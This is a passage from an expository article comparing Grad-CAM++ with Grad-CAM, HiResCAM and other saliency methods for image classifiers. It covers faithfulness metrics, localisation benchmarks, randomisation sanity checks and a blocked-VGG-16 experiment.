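Poppi and colleagues therefore added two measures. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap, as a percentage, so it is high when much of the heatmap is bright. Coherency is high when a method produces nearly the same heatmap for the explanation map as for the original image. They combined these with the Average Drop into a score called ADCC, the harmonic mean of coherency, 100% minus complexity, and 100% minus the Average Drop. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is very low, so Fake-CAM, which has a complexity of 100%, has an ADCC close to zero.

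They then tested the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks, including two versions of ResNeXt, a successor to ResNet. Each cell shows the Grad-CAM figure followed by the Grad-CAM++ figure, in per cent.

| Network | Average Drop | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42 / 32.88 | 15.65 / 26.33 | 53.52 / 75.65 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.90 / 17.85 | 23.04 / 44.63 | 69.98 / 74.24 |
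| ResNet-50 | 32.99 / 12.82 | 22.24 / 43.99 | 75.27 / 75.86 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38 / 11.38 | 22.51 / 43.94 | 76.40 / 76.34 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06 / 11.12 | 25.57 / 48.66 | 76.09 / 73.16 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12 / 9.74 | 25.45 / 46.27 | 77.62 / 74.61 |

Grad-CAM++ at least halves the Average Drop on every network, but on the ResNets its heatmaps are also about twice as large by the complexity measure. Its combined score, ADCC, is much higher on VGG-16, nearly level on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and lower on both ResNeXts. ADCC does not settle the dispute, because weighting its three parts equally is a choice. Coherency, one of those parts, also tends to favour large heatmaps because they alter the picture less, and Fake-CAM scores 100% on it.

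Some of these figures disagree with the original ones. For ResNet-50, the two papers report similar Average Drops for Grad-CAM (30.36% and 32.99%) but very different ones for Grad-CAM++ (28.90% and 12.82%). For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM++ figures are similar, but the Grad-CAM figures differ by 20 percentage points. The cause is unclear. Programs called Grad-CAM differ in how they treat negative gradients, and the way a program rescales a heatmap affects how dark the explanation map is.

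Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated the objection about size in the longer 2018 version of their paper, where they compared the methods at matched quantiles of the heatmap. At the 0.7 quantile, for instance, they blacked out the 70% of pixels with the lowest scores and left the rest at full brightness. Both methods should then leave the same amount of the picture visible and differ only in which pixels they keep. They plotted how much of its original confidence the network kept, and found that Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every quantile.

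The match is imperfect at low quantiles. If a heatmap is zero over 40% of the image, no pixel lies below the 0.3 quantile, so the whole image stays visible. But this should help Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are more likely to have large areas of zeros, so it doesn't weaken the authors' reply.

Two further tests by Poppi and colleagues support the reply, because they depend on how a heatmap ranks the pixels and not on its overall brightness. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-scoring, and a good heatmap makes the network's confidence fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and the confidence should rise quickly. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both tests with all six networks. Its lead in insertion was largest on VGG-16 (36.60 against 19.56) and smallest on ResNeXt-101 (62.90 against 61.04). Some of this lead may come from the zeros in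 Grad-CAM's heatmaps, since pixels with equal scores have no order. Still, size alone probably does not explain all of Grad-CAM++'s advantage on the confidence tests.

All these tests feed the network pictures unlike those it was trained on, and its confidence may fall for that reason alone. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) removed the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels from colonoscopy images and, as a control, removed the same number at random. The random removal also lowered the classifier's score for polyps, so a lower score alone does not show that a heatmap found the right pixels.

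### Independent tests of localisation

Independent researchers have found no consistent advantage for Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM in localisation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. On ResNet-50, the brightest point of the heatmap lay inside the object's bounding box for 98% of images with Grad-CAM and 97% with Grad-CAM++. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the boxes are so large that a random point would land inside about 60% of the time.

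Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls within the object's exact outline. The share was 58% for Grad-CAM, 51% for Grad-CAM++ and 18% for a random heatmap. Brightness outside the object lowers this score, but gaps in coverage do not, so a heatmap with a single bright spot on one of three dogs would score 100%. The result therefore does not contradict the VOC scores. Together, the two tests suggest that Grad-CAM++ covers more of both the object and the background.

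The other seven networks in the comparison were vision transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information between them. Grad-CAM placed a larger share of its brightness on the object than Grad-CAM++ did in six of these seven. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM++ heatmap fell inside the box for only 49% of images, worse than chance, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a defined heatmap for 78 of 100 images. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the denominator of the gradient coefficient, which can come close to zero. Activations in transformers can be negative, so the ReLU on the gradients does not keep the denominator away from zero.

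The choice of convolutional network also matters. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also tested whether the brightest part of a heatmap lies on the object, after averaging all heatmaps over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels to compare coarse and fine ones fairly. Grad-CAM++ was the best existing method on VGG-16, while Grad-CAM was among the leaders on ResNet-50. Similarly, Grad-CAM++'s advantage in the original confidence results was much larger on VGG-16.

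Tests on medical images have given mixed results. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) compared heatmaps with the outlines of brain tumours in MRI scans, and found a mean overlap of 0.259 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.157 for Grad-CAM. For each scan, the study used the threshold that gave the best match with the true outline, so both scores are higher than a doctor without the outline could expect. This also means that the higher score for Grad-CAM++ can't be due to a threshold that happened to suit it.

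Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ in the colonoscopy study. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco examined 172 polyp images that the classifier had scored at 0.90 or higher. The brightest point of the heatmap lay outside the polyp in 62.2% of cases with Grad-CAM++ and 50.6% with Grad-CAM. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 19 percentage points. However, the ranking of methods changed with the network.

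Some of these misses may come from the classifier rather than the heatmaps. Of the 721 training images with polyps, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and stained with dye, whereas the 172 test images showed ordinary polyps. The classifier may have learnt to look for signs of the procedure, in which case a faithful heatmap would often highlight areas away from the polyp. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* measured both faithfulness and agreement with areas that pathologists had marked on tissue images. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the marked areas, but SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the prediction among the parts of the input, was the most faithful.

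## Whether the heatmaps show what the network used

In the tissue images, the method that agreed best with the pathologists was not the most faithful one. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues found a similar mismatch between localization and faithfulness in brain scans (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, 2026). They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, once normally and once with an extra reward for Grad-CAM heatmaps that moved with the scan when it was flipped or cropped. With the extra reward, the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. But of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

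A heatmap that overlaps less with the tumour may still show what the network used, because earlier research had shown that a network can recognise the tumour types in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare the heatmap with the network rather than with the outline of the object.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimal test of this kind. A heatmap that explains a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learnt. In their weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, either progressively from the output layer to the input or in only one layer at a time. In their label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network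 can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but its variant Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that carries gradients back to the pixels and sets negative ones to zero at every ReLU. The result has sharp outlines, which hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM++ uses the same multiplication. It would probably fail too, because its outlines also come from guided backpropagation.

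Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++, and later papers have not clearly done so either. *Abs-CAM* (Zeng, 2022) and *Signature Activation* (2023) each apply the weight test to the new method they introduce and report that it passes. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to examine a network that recognizes hand signs. They also ran a weight test, but their abstract mentions it only for Grad-CAM.

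Grad-CAM++ would not necessarily pass the randomisation test that Grad-CAM passed. If only the layers after the last convolutional layer are randomised, the feature maps stay the same but the gradients become random. About half of Grad-CAM's map weights are then negative, so the maps partly cancel and the heatmap should change a lot. Grad-CAM++ has no negative map weights in a ReLU network, so its heatmap would probably change little and stay bright wherever many filters respond.

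A weakness of the test is that whether a heatmap counts as changed depends on how similarity is measured. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods that failed, when measured by SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images are. One possible reason is that coarse, smooth heatmaps score as similar on SSIM even when their bright areas move.

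Results also vary with the network. *TorchEsegeta* (2021) reports that in three image-segmentation networks, which label every pixel, the Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps vanished at the first stage of randomisation. A small change can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. When a network was trained on randomised data, a handwritten 3 was still visible in the original method's heatmap but not in the modified method's.

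Passing the test shows that the heatmap depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. A heatmap that changed randomly whenever the weights changed would also pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM passes these tests but can still highlight places that the network ignored. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this fault to the averaging of the gradients. Averaging gives each feature map a single weight, which scales the whole map even if later layers use its activations at one position and ignore them at another.

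Grad-CAM++ has the same fault, despite giving each gradient its own coefficient. It adds up the scaled gradients before it multiplies the feature map, so the coefficients can change how much a map counts but not where the map is bright. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and only then adds up the maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

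If a single feature map has two positions, both with an activation of 1, and the gradients are 2 at the first and 0 at the second, a small change at the second position would not affect the class score.

| Method | Calculation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | map weight (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | (1, 1) |
| Grad-CAM++ | coefficient 1/(2 + 2 × 2) = 1/6, map weight 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| HiResCAM | 2 × 1 and 0 × 1 | (2, 0) |

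The Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps differ only in scale, and both make the second position as bright as the first.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which pixels had no influence on the output. For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) therefore built a network that cannot use part of the image. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16 and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of each feature map to the first fully connected layer. The other 5 rows still receive information from lower in the image, because each activation depends on a patch of pixels much larger than its own grid cell. But the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

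After training on ImageNet, this network was still a reasonably good classifier. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For one set, they joined the top of an ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another from the same class. For the other, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on another, and cropped the results. Any brightness in the unseen strip is an error. Their score compares the strip with the whole heatmap $L$:

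$$100 \times \frac{\lVert L_{\text{strip}} \rVert}{\lVert L \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, so the score is not a percentage of the total brightness. A heatmap that was equally bright everywhere would score about 49, which is 100 times the square root of 0.24.

The table gives the results for eight methods in or related to the CAM family, including Opti-CAM, which Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau added in their 2025 IJCAI extended abstract.

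| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on both sets. The gradients in the blocked rows are exactly zero, so HiResCAM leaves the strip dark. Grad-CAM++ computes the same zeros but loses their positions when it sums the gradients. Grad-CAM++ probably does worse than Grad-CAM because it has no negative map weights to darken the second animal.

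Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ for images like these, with several objects of one class. Here Grad-CAM++ marked the second animal even though the network could not have used that animal.

The experiment used only one altered architecture. An ordinary VGG-16 has no blocked rows, so its gradients may differ less from place to place and the error may be smaller. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it covers only Grad-CAM in an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If that network has more than 20 filters and its lower half is blocked, the expected heatmap score is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including in the blocked half. They write that a similar analysis is possible for other methods, and they leave ResNet-like networks to future work.

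### When averaging does no harm

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raised the class score if the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows it. The class score is then a sum of activations, each multiplied by its own weight, plus a constant. The gradient at each position equals the weight there, so the HiResCAM scores add up to the class score minus the constant. The proof does not apply to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM still scored zero on the blocked version, because a position without influence has a gradient of zero in any network.

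In ResNets, DenseNets and other networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, all the gradients within a feature map are equal, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging them. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps for these networks. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) obtained nearly the same scores for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on ImageNet. At the lowest threshold, for example, both had an overlap of 38.76% with the object boxes.

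Grad-CAM++ does not match the other three methods on these networks, because it discards negative gradients and, when gradients are equal, gives smaller coefficients to maps with more total activation. If two feature maps are equally active at one position and the last layer weights them 1 and −1, their contributions to the class score cancel. Grad-CAM leaves that position dark, but Grad-CAM++ discards the negative contribution and makes it bright. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM therefore follows the network's computation more closely, although Grad-CAM++ had the lower Average Drop.

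Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that they could compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on networks where the two methods differ. They did not include Grad-CAM++. On VOC 2012, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped slightly better with the objects than HiResCAM's did (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet). Draelos and Carin also asked 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of heatmaps. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap to be larger and more focused on the object, even though HiResCAM is the method proven to show what these networks used. This is a reason for caution about the Grad-CAM++ trust study, in which people also chose the heatmaps that described the object better.

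### From feature maps to pixels

Even a heatmap that is exact for the last feature maps may mislead when enlarged to the size of the image, because an activation may not depend on the pixels at the matching position. Zhang and Günther tested this by altering an image in small steps to push the activations at one position towards zero, and recording which pixels changed. When a ResNet-101 processed a photograph of a bear, activations at some positions depended mostly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep networks for recognising faces, activations at the top of the feature maps depended on the middle of the face.

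They conclude that CAM-based heatmaps are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence is a set of example images, and they altered pixels that could change an activation, which may not be the pixels that produced it. But the blocked VGG-16 also supports their conclusion. Its 5 visible rows lie over the top 36% of the picture but receive information from the top 76%. HiResCAM has the same problem, so its score of zero in the unseen strip does not mean that it shows every pixel the network used.

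Zhang and Günther propose FAME, a method that looks for the pixels that most affect the class score when altered. They cite Grad-CAM++ but do not test it. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the network's performance fell. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27, where higher is better. With 50% removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, scoring 2.26 to FAME's 2.17.

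### Grad-CAM++ in a comparison of 16 maps

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) compared 14 methods, including Grad-CAM++, and two dummy maps, one of random noise and one from an edge detector. They used five convolutional networks on each of three image collections: ImageNet, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays.

Blacking out pixels produces unnatural pictures, so they designed a test that changes every pixel value by only one step on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that should lower the network's confidence. They then restored the original pixels, starting with those the heatmap scored highest, and measured how quickly the confidence recovered. They also ran the older insertion and deletion tests. The table gives averages over all 15 combinations of network and collection.

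| Map | New test (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.679 | 0.321 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
| Random noise | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on the new test and worse on the two older ones. The average scores differ by less than 0.02 on each test, and each method's scores typically vary by 0.1 or more between combinations, so the averages do not establish that either method is more faithful. The lead that Poppi and colleagues found for Grad-CAM++ on insertion and deletion evidently does not extend to every network and collection. The deletion test also looks unreliable, because random noise beat both methods on it.

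SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over many noisy copies of the image, came first on the new test. The test may favour it, because the test also uses gradients to choose its small changes to the pixels, so ranking pixels by their gradients roughly ranks them by how much those changes matter. Nieradzik and colleagues got the same ranking of methods with a stronger way of choosing the changes, but it also uses gradients. They suggest Grad-CAM++ or another CAM method, ReciproCAM, when SmoothGrad's heatmaps are too noisy.

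### Attribution as a causal question

Within two years of the first Grad-CAM++ preprint, three of its four authors, including Balasubramanian, argued that gradients "do not capture the causal influence" of an input on the output. Their paper, *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), treats attribution as a question of cause and effect. It lists Grad-CAM among the methods that work by sending signals back through the network.

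They object partly because the score for one input depends on the values of the other inputs. Their example is a function that multiplies two inputs, $y = ab$. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, here (2, 2). It gives $a$ a score of about 3.5 when the inputs are 3 and 5, and about 51 when they are 3 and 100, although $a$ is the same in both cases.

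Their alternative is to set one input to a chosen value $\alpha$, average the output over the other inputs, and subtract a baseline:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)\,] - \text{baseline}_i$$

The "do" means someone sets the input from outside, and the baseline is the average of the first term over all the values the input can take. The calculation assumes the inputs do not cause one another. It also averages over the other inputs, whereas a Grad-CAM++ heatmap is supposed to explain the output for one particular image.

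The 2019 paper also points out that when a heatmap looks wrong, readers can't tell from it alone whether the method or the network is at fault. It develops the causal method for feedforward and recurrent networks and leaves convolutional networks, the kind Grad-CAM++ explains, to future work.
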